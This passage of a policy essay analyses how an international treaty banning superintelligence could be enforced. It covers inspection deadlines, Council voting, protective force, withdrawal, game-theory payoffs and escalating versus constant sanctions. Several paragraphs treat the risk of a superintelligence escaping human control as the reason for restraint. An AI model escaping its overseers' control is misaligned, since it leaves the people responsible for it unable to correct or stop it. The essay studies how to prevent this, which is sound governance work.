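Only the early steps have deadlines, and none of the penalties is automatic. The complaint procedure follows the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an explanation. Scher and colleagues cut this to five because AI moves fast, and say that even five may be too long. If the Council acts at once, inspectors could enter a site about six days after a complaint. That is quick compared with the 12-month window in Gan's model, but it is 40% of the 15 days that Davidson's figures for an intelligence explosion imply for 2033.

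The Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and the draft requires consensus for an inspection, so each could apparently block inspections of its own sites. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, gives the Council 15 members and lets a majority decide such matters. No single state could then block an inspection, but the United States and China would have to accept that eight other governments could order inspectors into their most secret laboratories.

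Members can take the last step without a vote. Except in emergencies, a member must first try other measures, such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish its reasons and stop once the danger has passed, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. The other members promise not to retaliate against such measured actions. This promise could keep third countries out of the conflict, but a state that has already broken the main ban has little reason to honour it when missiles hit its data centers.

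Surrendering AI hardware would be a disabling penalty, but if the violator refuses to hand over its chips, the other states must fall back on sanctions or force. Using force against a nuclear power resembles the full embargo in the payoff table, but with far more harm to the state that uses it. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to be willing to use force once they understand the danger of superintelligence, but a government that put the risk at 1% might not be.

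Under the draft agreement, a state that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its advanced chips under supervision. It still faces protective actions afterwards if it works towards superintelligence. Yet the drafters acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and that sanctions did not stop its nuclear program. They mention stronger options, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips, but leave these out of the draft in favour of minimal deterrence.

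### The case that fear is enough

Katzke and Futerman doubt that an agreement on superintelligence needs strong enforcement. They model the choice as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone leaves its rival with 0 but gets only 2 itself, because it risks war, loss of control of its AI and the collapse of its own political system.

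With these payoffs, the temptation to defect is negative. A government that thinks its rival will comply with probability x expects 10x from complying and 2x + (1 − x) from racing, so it should comply if x is above one-ninth, or about 11%. Imperfect inspection would be enough to maintain that much trust. Katzke and Futerman expect that once leaders understand how dangerous a race is, the prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough".

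They also argue that no realistic commitment could change states' payoffs when survival is at stake. On this view, sanctions are unnecessary if leaders fear a race and too weak if they don't. But a modest sanction can save an agreement when leaders are only slightly tempted to race. Suppose a government thinks that racing alone would bring it a payoff of 11, so that it would prefer to race however much it trusted its rival. A penalty of 3 for racing alone would reduce that payoff to 8, and the government would then comply if it thought its rival was at least one-third likely to do the same.

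If racing alone were worth 100, no such sanction would help. The disagreement is mostly about what leaders would believe, and Katzke and Futerman's result depends on their assumption that leaders are rational and well informed. In their own illustration, a frightened government might still race. It sees a 10% chance that a superintelligence it builds will escape control, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds the system, even though both countries would be safer if neither did.

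In practice, Katzke and Futerman's position is closer to MIRI's than it first appears. Both expect that a state building superintelligence would risk attack by its rivals. Scher and colleagues want the treaty to state this threat, so that everyone understands it, and to limit its use, while Katzke and Futerman think leaders can work out the threat for themselves.

### Starting low or starting at the top

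Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities share pastures, forests and irrigation water, gives the best-known argument for starting with small penalties. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she lists graduated sanctions among the features of long-lasting arrangements. In some Japanese villages, for example, a patrol that caught someone breaking the rules for the common forest might demand a little money or saké, while a serious or repeated offence could lead to ostracism. A small first penalty suits an honest mistake or a family in trouble. It also shows others that the patrol is catching offenders, so they don't feel foolish for obeying.

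These communities could wait because one load of stolen firewood didn't ruin the forest. For sanctions between states, however, Hufbauer and his co-authors recommend full strength from the start, because gradual pressure gives the target time to find other suppliers and rally its public.

The choice matters more when a violation can succeed before penalties reach their maximum. Suppose a secret project takes six months and is worth 80 to its owner, and that penalties stop once it succeeds because success makes the owner too strong to punish. One penalty schedule starts at 2 a month and doubles every month. Another imposes 40 a month from the start.

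| Months left when inspectors find the project | Total under the rising schedule | Total under the constant schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 126 | 240 |
| 4 | 30 | 160 |
| 2 | 6 | 80 |
| 1 | 2 | 40 |

Under the rising schedule, a state loses more than its project is worth only if inspectors find the project almost immediately. Under the constant schedule, it loses at least as much as the project is worth if they find it with at least two months left. But an honest state that needs a month to prove its innocence loses 40 under the constant schedule and only 2 under the rising one, so governments would be more reluctant to start the constant schedule on weak evidence. The three European governments waited six years to use a snapback that would restore every UN sanction on Iran at once, and they might have acted sooner if they could have restored just one.

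Starting with a mild sanction makes sense for late declarations and other offences that leave time to respond. For a suspected prohibited training run, the first sanction has to be severe enough to stop the project and easy to reverse. A temporary shutdown of the data center would meet both conditions, but an outsider can impose one only if it already controls the power or the chips. Escalating tariffs don't provide that control, and a state about to win the AI race has no reason to grant it.
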